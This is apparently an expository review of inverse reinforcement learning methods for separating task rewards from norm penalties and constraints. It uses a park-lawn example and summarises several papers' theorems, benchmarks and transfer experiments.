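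Each binding norm adds at most one free number, whereas the general split between task reward and penalty left one for every pair of state and action. The ambiguity is smaller because the observer knows $\psi$, which specifies which acts count towards the norm and in what proportion. An observer who knew the same about a fine, but not its size, would also have a single unknown number. Even one unknown number can reverse a conclusion about what someone likes. It can also make a learned reward unreliable elsewhere, since Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such a reward is reliable under arbitrary new limits and nearby transitions only if it is correct up to a constant. They also give a rank condition under which restricting the form of the reward removes the ambiguity.

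### Norms that do not bind

If the park raises the quota to 90 per cent, the walker crosses on 88 per cent of mornings, just as she would with no quota. The shadow price is zero, so the extra term disappears and an unconstrained learner correctly infers a task reward of 2.

Until a walker reaches her quota of crossings, the quota has no effect on her behaviour. This is the best case for someone who wants to learn the task reward, but the worst for someone who wants to learn a society's norms. By contrast, any expected fine for crossing lowers a soft-optimal walker's crossing rate at least slightly, even if she would rarely have crossed anyway.

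A person's behavior can therefore reveal her task reward in some situations and hide it in others. If a driver dislikes speed, how far below the limit she drives shows how much she dislikes it. But we learn only that a driver would not prefer to go slower if she always drives exactly at the limit.

### Learning a penalty in place of a limit

Because a limit and a correctly weighted penalty produce the same behaviour, an algorithm may not need to model the limit. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) considers a learner that is given the task reward and must infer the cost function. Existing methods adjust the cost function, its weight and the policy in three nested loops. If the learner may multiply its cost function by any non-negative number, it can include the weight in the cost function and drop one loop. In the paper's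 continuous-control benchmarks, the simpler method matched or outperformed the earlier ones.

Yue and colleagues analysed how much data such methods need to estimate the full set of answers that fit. Up to constants, their bound for learning a cost function is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the bound for learning a penalty, or 100 times when $\gamma=0.9$. But a learned penalty may fail to keep an agent within the limit in a new environment. Turning the penalty back into a limit is also difficult. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this requires the shadow price, and finding the shadow price amounts to solving the constrained problem.

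The learner's reward must also be flexible enough to represent the penalty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this in a grid of 36 cells, where the expert could spend at most 2 per cent of its discounted time in each of two zones. They measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures, a sum that can reach 2. A learner that ignored the limits and could attach rewards only to cells on the edge of the grid had an error of 0.095. With a reward for every cell, the error fell to 0.009. Learners that took the limits into account had errors below 0.00001 with either kind of reward. In theory, the learner with a reward for every cell could have matched the expert perfectly without knowing the limits, so its remaining error probably came from the optimisation.

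### Options the person never had

A person who obeys a ban absolutely has, in effect, fewer options. If the park forbids crossing and the walker would never consider breaking the rule, going round is her only option. An observer who believes she was free to cross will conclude from ten thousand mornings without a crossing that she hates the idea, with a reward below about −8, when the true value is 2. If the observer knows about the ban, those mornings reveal nothing about the reward for crossing, which could be any number, whereas the quota gave a lower bound.

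*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this mistake in general. A *choice set* is the set of options a person chooses from, and an observer misspecifies it by assuming the wrong set. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that thinks she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The shopper overlooked the cheaper packet, but the robot would draw the same false conclusion if a norm had ruled it out.

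They ran simulations in four gridworlds with patches of lava. A simulated human picked the best route from one set of routes, and a robot interpreted the choice as if it came from another. *Regret* is how much worse the robot then performs, by the human's true reward, than it would have with the correct set. Three of their cases are relevant to norms:

| What the robot gets wrong | Mean regret |
|---|---|
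| It imagines extra options, but the best option was open to the human | −0.04 |
| It imagines extra options, including the best one | 0.23 |
| It imagines the best option and also overlooks some that the human had | 2.06 |

The first row resembles a ban on something the person didn't want to do anyway, and the second resembles a ban that changes what she does. In the first case, the robot wrongly infers that she rejected the forbidden option, but she would have rejected it if it had been allowed, so the inference does no harm on average and may even help slightly.

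In the third case, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose the walker would most like to cross, but the norm rules that out, so she takes the short path around instead of the long one. A robot that considers all three routes correctly infers that she prefers the short path to the long one, but wrongly infers that she also prefers it to crossing. If the robot overlooks the long path, it makes only the wrong inference.

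The median regret was zero in every case, and a few very large regrets, the worst nearly 25, account for much of the high mean in the last row. Freedman and colleagues drew the sets of routes at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. In a separate test with a more natural restriction, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal. She therefore chose a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that she had rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether, and the regret was 0.67.

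Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers give the robot a generous choice set so that it is less likely to overlook options the human had. This advice is riskier where norms are involved. People seldom forbid what nobody wants to do, so the options that a generous set wrongly includes will often be ones the person would have preferred.

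## What an absorbed penalty does in a new setting

A learned reward that has absorbed a penalty does no harm as long as the surroundings, the task and the enforcement stay the same. Suppose a delivery robot learns its reward by watching the walker, then chooses its own route and, like her, crosses the lawn on 27 per cent of mornings. If the park fines the robot's owner on the same terms as it fines her, 27 per cent is the right rate for a robot that shares her aims.

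Even in this case, the robot's designers would count the penalty twice if they looked up the fine and subtracted its expected cost of 3 from the learned reward, which already includes it. The robot would then assign crossing a value of −4 and cross on only 1.8 per cent of mornings.

### Four changes

An absorbed penalty is misleading when a change affects the task reward and the penalty differently. The table compares the walker with the robot under two versions of the norm, a fine and a quota. Crossing is worth 2 to the walker in both versions. Under the fine, she also expects to lose 3 if she crosses, and the robot has learned a reward of −1 for crossing. Under the quota, she may cross on at most three mornings in four, and the robot, which has no information about the quota, has learned a reward of 1.10.

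| What changes | Fine: walker crosses | Fine: robot crosses | Quota: walker crosses | Quota: robot crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 27% | 75% | 75% |
| The norm and its sanction disappear | 88% | 27% | 88% | 75% |
| The expected fine doubles, or the quota falls to 50% | 1.8% | 27% | 50% | 75% |
| The shortcut's value rises from 2 to 5, and the robot adds the 3 | 88% | 88% | 75% | 98% |
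| Half of all attempts to cross fail (figures are for attempts) | 12% | 38% | 73% | 63% |

When the norm disappears, the robot is too cautious. A robot that acted optimally under the old fine would do even worse than the table suggests, because it would never cross and would give up 2 every morning. If the rule still stands and only the inspectors have gone, the robot's caution is less clearly a mistake. It breaks the rule less often than the walker, but only because it still acts on a fine that nobody will collect.

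When the sanction grows, the robot breaks the norm more often than the walker, because the penalty it absorbed doesn't grow with the fine. Under the quota, its designers can fix this by giving it the new limit. A robot that values crossing at 1.10 and must stay within 50 per cent will cross on exactly 50 per cent of mornings. But telling it that the quota has been lifted doesn't help, since 1.10 is still too low.

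If the shortcut becomes more valuable, the result depends on whether the norm is a fine or a quota. A walker in enough of a hurry will risk the fine, and the robot is right to do the same. But she can't pay to exceed the quota, so she stays at 75 per cent while the robot goes far over the limit.

A change in the dynamics can cause either mistake. In the last row, the gate on the far side of the lawn is locked half the time, and when the walker finds it locked, she turns back and saves nothing. Both norms apply whenever she steps on the grass, even if she doesn't get across. Under the fine, an attempt is now worth 1 − 3 = −2 to her. The robot attached its −1 to completed crossings, so it values an attempt at −0.5 and tries too often. Under the quota, an attempt is worth 1 to the walker, and she no longer wants to use her full allowance. The robot values an attempt at 0.55 and tries too rarely.

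### What a reward must get right to transfer

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out how accurate a learned reward must be to remain valid after such changes. They consider an observer who knows the norms' limits and has found all the task rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. They say the method *generalises* to a set of new transitions and limits if all those rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour for each combination in the set.

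Their Theorem 4.12 concerns every set of transitions close to the original ones, combined with every possible limit. It says that the method generalises to all of these if and only if

$$\{\text{task rewards that fit}\}\ \subseteq\ \{\,r^*+c\ :\ c\in\mathbb{R}\,\},$$

where $r^*$ is the expert's true task reward and $c$ is the same number for every state and action. The theorem assumes strict feasibility and an expert who is optimal for one of the candidate rewards. It also assumes a strictly convex regulariser that, like the entropy bonus, becomes infinitely steep as the probability of an action approaches zero. The proof shows that, however small the permitted change, there are two new sets of transitions that between them expose any error other than a constant.

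The condition never holds if there is more than one state and the reward can be any function of state and action, because potential shaping alone can change the reward by more than a constant.

"Every possible limit" includes limits so loose that they never bind, so the theorem also covers a norm that disappears. A learner that ignores a binding norm absorbs its shadow price into the reward for some acts but not others, so the learned reward differs from the true one by more than a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that such a reward may fail once the constraint is gone. The robot in the table fails this way, crossing on 75 per cent of mornings instead of 88.

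The theorem requires identical behaviour, which is more than most users need. In the two-state park, the size of the error depends on how the setting changes. Two rewards fitted the walker's behaviour, one with $V(\text{lawn})=0$ and one with $V(\text{lawn})=-4$. If one in ten of her attempts to step onto the lawn now leaves her on the path, the two rewards predict that she will attempt the step 10 and 12 per cent of the time respectively, a difference few people would care about. If the lawn instead shrinks to a strip that she crosses in a single step, ending up back on the path, they predict 10 and 45 per cent.

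### A penalty and a ban on the same cell

The worst failures occur when the norm is a ban and the learner has replaced it with a finite penalty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example. An expert can take a short path worth 10, which passes through a certain cell, or a longer path worth 9, which avoids it. She always takes the longer path. A learner that knows these rewards can explain her choice in two ways:

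- The cell is off limits.
- Entering the cell costs $1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is any positive number. The short path is then worth $9-\eta$, just less than the long one.

Both explanations reproduce her behaviour exactly, but they lead to different choices in an environment where the short path is still worth 10 and the long one is worth only $9-2\eta$. A learner that treats the cell as off limits still takes the long path. A learner that kept the penalty values the short path at $9-\eta$, so it goes through the cell. With $\eta=0.5$, it values the short path at 8.5 and the long path at 8.

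The expert's behaviour showed only that the penalty was more than 1. Whatever penalty above 1 the learner chose, some new pair of paths would differ by more than that. A designer could set the penalty at 1,000, which would work as a ban in most settings, but nothing in the data supports that number. If the robot has a one-in-a-hundred chance of slipping onto the cell whenever it passes, a penalty of 1,000 lowers its expected reward by 10 per pass, and it may refuse a delivery worth 9. An absolute ban is worse in this respect, because it rules out every route with any chance of a slip.

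Yue and colleagues call the learned penalty a *reward correction*. In their example, the unsafe path is worth 2 and the safe one 1. The correction for the unsafe cell is $-1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is a small positive number, so the corrected unsafe path is worth less than the safe one. In the new environment, the unsafe path is worth $2+\beta$ and the safe one $1-\beta$. The same correction reduces the unsafe path's value to 1, which is still more than the safe path's.

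Another example uses a grid with two columns and five rows. The agent starts at the bottom left, earns 10 for reaching the top left, and may not enter the cell halfway up the left column. The discount factor is 0.7. From the cell just below the forbidden one, going straight up is worth 4.90 and the detour through the right column is worth 2.40. A correction of −3 on the forbidden cell lowers the value of going up to 1.90, so the agent takes the detour, as the expert does.

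In the new environment the goal is worth 20, and movement in four of the cells is partly random. Going up is now worth −3 + 9.80 = 6.80 and the detour 4.05, so the agent walks through the forbidden cell. Most of this difference comes from the larger reward. Without the randomness, the detour would be worth 4.80, which is still less than 6.80, and a goal worth slightly more than 12 would be enough to make the agent enter the forbidden cell despite the correction.

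Their Theorem 5.3 states the general condition. Let $Q(a)$ be the value of an action in the old environment with the correction included, and let $\Delta(a)$ be the amount by which that value rises in the new one. The agent switches from the expert's action $a_E$ to the forbidden action $a_C$ if

$$Q(a_E)-Q(a_C)\ <\ \Delta(a_C)-\Delta(a_E),$$

and the same holds with every other lawful action in place of $a_E$. In the grid, the expert's action was ahead by 0.50. The forbidden action gained 4.90 and the detour only 1.65, a difference of 3.25.

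The theorem mostly restates that the agent takes the forbidden action when that action ranks highest, and it gives no estimate of how often this will happen. But the proof usefully splits each $\Delta$ into three parts, due to the new reward, the new transitions and the new policy that the agent follows afterwards, any of which can make a correction fail.

### Whether explicit constraints are worth the trouble

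Methods that infer constraints are harder to run than methods that use corrections, and papers that compare the two reach different conclusions, so these examples are not enough to show that a learner should infer constraints instead.

Hugessen and colleagues tested their method, which absorbs the shadow price into the cost function, on five simulated bodies (an ant, a half-cheetah, a two-legged walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum). Most of these had to stay out of part of the track. The researchers trained each method for five million steps with five random seeds, and recorded the share of episodes with any violation and the reward the agent collected before its first violation.

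They compared their simplest version with MECL, a standard method that adjusts the multiplier separately. They summarised each measure by its mean, its median, the mean of the middle half of the runs, and the average shortfall from a target score. The simple version had a significantly lower violation rate on three of these four statistics. It usually collected more reward too, though the difference was not always significant.

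A second version also discouraged the learner from assigning costs to the expert's own steps, kept separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodically reset the last layer of a network. It collected significantly more reward than MECL on all four statistics and had a significantly lower violation rate on three. When 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the half-cheetah demonstrations contained violations, it also collected more reward than MECL, but the difference was significant only at 20 per cent. Both methods had almost no violations there.

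Hugessen and colleagues don't claim that their approach is always better. Results varied considerably between runs, and the new method and MECL used different algorithms to train the policy, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers also tested each agent in the environment where it had learned the constraint, so they didn't measure transfer.

Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches in theory and then moved them to new environments. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, rewards up to $R_{\max}$ and a target accuracy of $\epsilon$, they show that these numbers of samples are enough, apart from logarithmic factors:

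$$\text{correction: } \frac{4\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2},\qquad\qquad \text{cost function: } \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\epsilon^2}.$$

At the discount factor of 0.7 that they use in their grids, the extra factor in the second bound is about 11. They attribute it to the learner also having to estimate which actions would have earned more than the expert's in order to find the cost function. The number $\sigma$ also grows when some of these differences in reward are small, because the learner then finds it hard to tell a forbidden action that would have earned more from one that was no better.

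Both formulas are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so the larger bound doesn't prove that learning a cost function needs more data. In the experiments, though, the correction did stabilize sooner.

To test transfer, Yue and colleagues used four grids of seven by seven cells, with three random seeds. The agent moved at random 5 per cent of the time in the original grids and 10 per cent in the new ones. The reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four grids. In the new grids, agents with a learned correction entered forbidden cells, while agents with a learned cost function ended up avoiding them and collected about as much reward as an expert would. The result was similar in a half-cheetah test, where the researchers multiplied all rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the agent's observations.

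These tests are weaker evidence against corrections than they look, because much of the change only rescales the reward. All the reward in the grids comes from the goal, so raising it from 1 to 7 multiplies every route's reward by seven and would not change how an optimal agent with no norms behaves. Multiplying the correction by seven as well would have preserved the original balance. In the two-column grid, if the correction doubles along with the goal's reward, going up is worth −6 + 9.80 = 3.80, which is less than the detour's 4.05 even with the random movement. The survey's example is stronger evidence, because the paths there change in value relative to each other and rescaling would not help.

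Hugessen and colleagues also deny that their method gives up transfer. They point out that the function it learns is the cost function times some positive number. A designer can therefore use it as the cost in a new constrained problem in the new environment and recalculate the multiplier. Yue and colleagues instead added the old correction to the new reward. Part of the dispute is therefore about how to use the learned function rather than how to learn it.

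This reply works well for a ban, because the limit is zero and it makes no difference whether the forbidden cell has a penalty of 1 or 3. Quotas are harder, because the limit has to be in the same units as the learned penalty. But if the quota binds, the limit can be calculated from the expert's behaviour. A learner given that crossing is worth 2 will infer a penalty of 0.90 per crossing. The walker crosses on 75 per cent of mornings, so her average penalty is 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675 a morning. A robot whose average penalty is limited to 0.675 a morning will cross on no more than 75 per cent of mornings, even when the shortcut is worth 5. This limit works without separating out how much of the 0.90 is the shadow price.

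This requires the learned function to be proportional to the true cost, and a correction needn't be. For Yue and colleagues, a correction is any change to the reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. In the survey's example, a bonus of 1.5 for taking the long path would qualify, but a designer who read it as a cost function would find nothing forbidden. One version of Hugessen and colleagues' method makes such a correction less likely by discouraging costs on the expert's own steps and favouring positive costs elsewhere.

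### What a learned constraint can still get wrong

A learned ban also has gaps. Yue and colleagues' guarantee, Lemma 5.2, covers only acts that would have earned more than the expert's behaviour in both the old environment and the new one. If the park also bans walking on a second lawn that isn't on the walker's way to anywhere, a learner has no reason to infer that ban, and a robot delivering to a café beyond the lawn would cross it. The learner could forbid everything the expert never did, but Yue and colleagues reject this because it would rule out many harmless ways of doing the new task better.

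If the limit is positive, a learned cost function can fail even on acts it covers. In one of Yue and colleagues' cases, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8 (ignoring discounting, which scales everything equally). The learner infers a cost of 0.85, which fits the expert's behaviour because it is enough to rule out the cell. In the new environment, an attempt to enter the cell succeeds only 90 per cent of the time. The true expected cost is then 0.9, still over the limit, but the learner calculates 0.765 and attempts to enter.

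Cost functions work better than the correction when only the reward changes. With a limit of 0.015 in one of the grids, Yue and colleagues raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The correction kept the agent within the limit up to a reward of 1.4 and failed from 1.6 onwards, while the cost function worked throughout. They explain that a new reward doesn't directly change the expected cost of an act, though it can do so indirectly by changing how the agent behaves afterwards.

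They also prove a bound on an agent's performance loss under a learned ban. The bound depends on the error in the learned cost, the difference between the old and new transitions, and how inaccurate the learned cost is for the best lawful behaviour under the new reward. It is probably too loose to be useful in practice, because it multiplies one of these errors by the number of actions raised to the power $2+1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 17 million for four actions and $\gamma=0.9$.

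Inferring a ban can also make a robot too cautious. Someone who never crosses because the expected fine is 3 and the shortcut is worth 2 leaves the same record as someone who would never break the rule. A robot that infers a ban from this record will walk round the lawn even when it is carrying medicine to a person who has collapsed, although the person avoiding the fine would have crossed and paid it. A correction suits norms that people would break if the benefit exceeded the penalty, and a constraint suits norms they would never break, but the behaviour in the original setting often fits both. If the designers can't find out which kind of norm they have, they must decide which mistake would be worse.

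### Constraints that depend on the dynamics

The survey describes the ban on its forbidden cell as independent of the transitions and the reward. This is true of the ban itself, but a learner may infer a broader one. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider someone who drives through a forest without hitting a tree. The real constraint is the position of the tree. But the driver is also never so close and so fast that she can't stop or swerve, so a learner that sees only her safe journeys will count those situations as forbidden too.

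Let $F$ be the set of states that break the rule. The *backward reachable tube* of $F$ contains the states from which breaking it is inevitable:

$$\mathrm{BRT}(F)=\{\,s : \text{every policy that starts from } s \text{ enters } F \text{ sooner or later}\,\}.$$

(The full definition also allows for worst-case disturbances, such as wind.) The tube includes $F$ itself. It depends on the dynamics, because a car with better brakes can recover from situations where another would crash.

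Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert who must avoid $F$ and an expert who must avoid the whole tube have the same optimal policies. Since $F$ lies inside the tube, any policy that avoids the tube also avoids $F$. The converse holds because a policy that enters the tube is bound to enter $F$. The learner therefore can't determine from safe demonstrations, however many it sees, which of the two sets the expert had to avoid.

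They then show that, with exact optimisation and a perfect classifier, one round of a common type of algorithm returns precisely the backward reachable tube. Real algorithms only approximate these conditions. The algorithm begins with no constraint and trains a soft-optimal learner, which visits forbidden and doomed states as well as safe ones. A classifier then compares the learner's states with the expert's and assigns an infinite cost to those that only the learner visits.

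The same thing can happen with a social rule. Suppose nobody is allowed in the park after 9:00, and a walker needs ten minutes to get from the far lawn to the gate. She is never on the far lawn after 8:50, so a learner infers that nobody is allowed there after 8:50. Following the inferred rule does no harm to anyone who walks at her speed, but a jogger who could reach the gate in four minutes would leave the lawn six minutes earlier than necessary.

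Whether the inferred rule works for a slower visitor depends on how she uses it. A person on crutches who needs twenty minutes to leave might check only whether she is allowed on the far lawn at that moment. She would then stay until ten to nine and still be in the park after nine. If she plans ahead using her own walking speed, she will know to leave by twenty to nine, because the learner also inferred that being in the park after nine is forbidden. Qadri and colleagues conclude that one can't naively transfer a learned constraint between different dynamics. When the new agent knows its own dynamics and plans far enough ahead, transferring the exact tube takes away some of its freedom but doesn't make it break the rule.

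## Separation by fixing the task reward or its form

The most direct way to tell a task reward from a norm penalty is to know one of them already. If a park manager knows that crossing the lawn is worth 2 to a walker, and infers from the walker's behaviour that the total reward for crossing is −1, the penalty must be −3.

With more than one state, subtracting the task reward isn't enough, because behaviour determines the total reward only up to potential shaping. The observer also has to know one lawful action in each state, such as staying on the path. This anchor action has zero penalty, so its total reward equals its task reward. The anchor fixes the total reward of every other action, and subtracting the task reward leaves the penalty. If a penalty comes out positive, the observer is wrong about the task reward, the anchor or the behavioural model.

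### Finding bans when the task reward is known

Most methods that start from a known task reward look for bans instead of penalties. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a *nominal reward*, which serves as the task reward, and a model of the environment that omits the bans. The nominal reward can be a simple goal, such as reaching the exit quickly, or a reward learned from behaviour before the bans existed.

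They assume that the probability of a route $\tau$ grows exponentially with its reward, as long as the route breaks no ban. For a set of bans $C$,

$$P(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if } \tau \text{ obeys } C,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\text{ obeys }C}e^{r(\tau)}.$$

Every extra ban shrinks $Z(C)$, which raises the probability of the remaining routes. But if a single demonstration breaks the ban, the probability of the whole record drops to zero. The best-fitting ban therefore removes as much of the expected behaviour as possible without removing anything the demonstrators did.

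The algorithm builds up a list of bans:

1. Predict how a soft-optimal agent would behave with the nominal reward and the bans found so far.
2. For each candidate ban, work out what share of the predicted routes would break it at any point. A candidate covers a single state, a single action or a single feature of the environment.
3. Set aside the candidates that some demonstration breaks, and pick the one with the largest share among the rest.
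4. Add it to the list and start again, unless it would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

The algorithm considers bans one at a time because, if it could ban any set of acts at once, it would always get the best fit by banning everything the demonstrators never did. Picking the best single ban each time isn't always optimal, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the resulting list removes at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best list of the same length would remove.

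They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated routes and the predicted ones. A ban that removes a share $m$ of the predicted routes lowers this divergence by $-\log(1-m)$. With their threshold of 0.1, the algorithm stops once no remaining candidate ban would remove more than about 9.5 per cent of the predicted routes.

Suppose the walker never crosses the lawn, and the observer knows that crossing is worth 2 to her. The model predicts that she would cross on 88 per cent of mornings, so a ban improves the fit by 2.13, far above the threshold, and the algorithm adds it. If she crosses even once, the algorithm can't add the ban. It would therefore find no norm for the walker who fears a fine and crosses on 27 per cent of mornings, even though the known reward predicts 88 per cent. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the demonstrations must contain no violations.

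The threshold also doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. A walker who is free to cross still goes round on 12 per cent of mornings, and an observer who saw her only on one of those mornings would infer a ban. With ten mornings, that mistake is very unlikely. But if she would take another route on 10 per cent of mornings, there is a 35 per cent chance that she doesn't take it in ten mornings, and the algorithm would then infer that it is banned.

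Scobee and Sastry's own tests fit this pattern. In a nine-by-nine grid, an agent travelled from the bottom left to the bottom right and preferred short routes. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly found bans on a feature, an action and some states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent with that goal would rarely do anyway. With fewer demonstrations or a lower threshold, more of the bans it inferred were false.

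Scobee and Sastry also used other researchers' data from 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and based the nominal reward on walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle but missed some of its squares, and it added three bans that corresponded to nothing. The missed squares matter little, because the bans it found already made people unlikely to step there.

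An obstacle is an easy case because researchers can remove it and see how people walk without it. Researchers studying a long-established social norm may have no record of behavior from before it existed, and would have to guess the nominal reward.

### Learned constraint functions

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm needs a finite list of states and known transitions. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, remove both requirements by replacing the list of bans with a neural network. The network's output $\zeta(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and estimates whether action $a$ is allowed in state $s$. The method still takes the task reward as given.

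Training alternates between two steps. First, the method trains a policy to earn as much task reward as it can under the current constraint. Then it adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\underset{\text{expert}}{\text{mean}}\ g(\tau)\;-\;\underset{\text{policy}}{\text{mean}}\ g(\tau),\qquad g(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\tau).$$

The first mean is over the expert's trajectories, the second is over trajectories of the first step's policy, and $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the network's outputs along a trajectory. The adjustment makes the network rate the expert's actions as more permissible and the policy's as less so, and the two terms cancel when the policy behaves like the expert. An extra term pushes the outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

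Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated half-cheetah and a simulated four-legged ant, neither of which could move backward past a certain point. Both learned to perform as well as the expert. Agents trained by a competing method, which adds $\log\zeta$ to the reward instead of solving a constrained problem, also matched the expert.

The two methods' results differed when the researchers transferred the constraints learned on the ant to two other robots, a simple point with a different reward and an ant with two disabled legs. The robots reached expert level only with the new method's constraint. The rival method's constraint prevented violations, but agents that obeyed it earned less reward than agents trained with no constraint, probably because it forbade too much. For the point robot, however, the researchers had retrained the networks on position alone, because the rest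 of the ant's state doesn't apply to a point. That restriction built in strong information about what the constraint depends on.

Another test is more informative about norms. An agent is supposed to drive laps round a track and earns a reward of 3 whenever it drives onto a tile marked with a dollar. When trained on that reward alone, it moves back and forth on one tile instead. The expert drives laps, and the method used its demonstrations to learn a constraint that prevents the back-and-forth movement.

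This is useful to a designer, but the learned constraint contains whatever the assumed reward leaves out, and the demonstrations can't show whether the expert was following a rule against stepping back and forth or wanted to drive laps.

### When the assumed task reward is wrong

If the observer assumes a task reward $\hat r$ when the true one is $r$, the penalty she infers is

$$\hat p = R-\hat r = p+(r-\hat r).$$

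Her whole error goes into the penalty. Each walker in this table has a total reward of −1 for crossing and crosses on 27 per cent of mornings.

| True task reward | True penalty | Assumed task reward | Inferred penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 2 | −3 | Correct |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | −3 | A false norm |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 | A hidden norm |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | +1 | Impossible, so the observer notices a mistake |

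Assuming the wrong noise level causes a similar error. Suppose a walker faces no norm, values crossing at 2 and has $\beta=1$, so she crosses on 88 per cent of mornings. An observer who thinks that $\beta=0.5$ will infer a total reward of 1 and a penalty of −1. The observer has mistaken some of her carelessness for the effect of a rule.

Small errors in the assumed reward matter less when inferring a ban. If the walker never crosses, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm infers a ban whenever the observer thinks crossing is worth more than about −2.25, so it hardly matters whether she assumes 1 or 3. Missing a motive altogether is much worse. Someone with severe hay fever, for whom crossing is worth −8, would cross on about 3 mornings in 10,000 even without a rule, but an observer who considered only the time saved would infer a ban.

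The algorithm can also miss a real ban. An observer who thinks that crossing is worth −3 expects it on only 4.7 per cent of mornings, which is below the cut-off, so the algorithm would never infer a ban, however long the record. Yet a walker with that reward who was free to cross would have less than a 1 per cent chance of going 100 mornings without crossing.

People's motives are rarely as simple as the rewards these methods assume. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drivers who choose their speed and their distance from the next car based on traffic, weather, the rules of the road and social norms. A method that takes speed as the only task reward would count both the norms and a driver's own fear of crashing as constraints.

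Liu and colleagues say that methods in this field generally assume observable rewards to guarantee identifiability, and their benchmark does too. Because the true constraints of human drivers are unknown, the benchmark uses simulated experts trained under constraints the researchers chose.

It then scores each method by how often the resulting policy breaks the true constraint and how much reward the policy collects before breaking it. Because these scores measure only the policy, they would not drop if a method wrongly banned a place that no good route passes through.

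### Restricting what the task reward can depend on

An observer may know what sort of thing a person cares about without knowing how much. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition (Proposition 4.14) under which this is enough. They assume that the observer knows which acts count towards each norm, and that the task reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r=\Phi w$, with unknown weights $w$. Their condition is

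$$\operatorname{rank}[\Phi,\Xi]=\operatorname{rank}\Phi+\operatorname{rank}\Xi,$$

where the columns of $\Xi$ are the shaping terms and the norms' cost functions. In plain words, the features must not overlap with shaping or with the norms: apart from zero, no reward made from the features can also be made by combining shaping terms and costs.

For a soft-optimal agent, any two task rewards that fit the behaviour differ by a shaping term plus multiples of the binding norms' costs. If both rewards are made from the features, so is their difference. Under the condition, only a zero difference can take both forms, so the two rewards are the same.

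In the single-lawn example, the observer can't separate the task reward from the norm penalty, whatever features they choose. There are only two options, walking round the lawn and crossing it. Shaping can add the same number to the reward for both, and the norm penalty can change the reward for crossing by any amount, so together they can produce every possible pair of rewards.

A second lawn can help. Suppose that each morning the walker can go round, cross a small lawn to save 1 minute, or cross a large lawn to save 3 minutes. The observer assumes the walker cares only about time.

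| | Walk round | Small lawn | Large lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Norm's cost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Minutes saved | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Any combination of the first two rows gives both lawns the same number, but the minutes differ between the lawns. The ranks are 1 for the minutes, 2 for shaping and cost, and 3 for all three together, so the condition holds. If both lawns saved 2 minutes, the row of minutes would be twice the row of costs, so the combined rank would be 2 and the condition would fail.

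Suppose a minute is worth 1 to her and the park lets her onto the grass on at most half of mornings. With $\beta=1$, she goes round on 50 per cent of mornings, takes the large lawn on 44 per cent and the small one on 6 per cent. Both lawns count equally towards the quota, so the log-odds of 2 between them come entirely from the two extra minutes, which makes each minute worth 1.

The log-odds of crossing the small lawn rather than going round should then be 1, but they are −2.13, so the shadow price is 3.13. An expected fine of 3.13 would lead to the same behaviour, and the same calculation would recover the fine.

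The condition doesn't guarantee that the assumed form is right. If the walker dislikes wet grass by 1 and expects a fine of 2, she acts exactly like someone who cares only about minutes and expects a fine of 3, so the observer mistakes her dislike for part of the norm penalty. Adding a feature for being on grass wouldn't help, because it would apply in exactly the same places as the norm penalty and the condition would fail. Watching her at more lawns wouldn't reveal the mistake either, though it would show whether each minute is worth the same to her. The method works only if nothing she personally cares about varies in the same way as the norm.

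Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the condition in their 36-cell grid, which had two zones where the expert could spend only limited time. Moves succeeded 90 per cent of the time and otherwise took the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The true reward was 0.5 in each of two cells and zero elsewhere.

One class of rewards allowed a separate value for each of the 20 edge cells, and it met the condition. The other allowed a separate value for every cell and failed the condition because it could reproduce the penalty for entering a zone.

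They then removed the limits and measured how far each learner's behaviour was from the expert's, on the same 0-to-2 scale.

| | Reward on edge cells only | Reward on any cell |
|---|---|---|
| Learner knew the limits | 0.0000001 | 0.021 |
| Learner ignored the limits | 0.24 | 0.28 |

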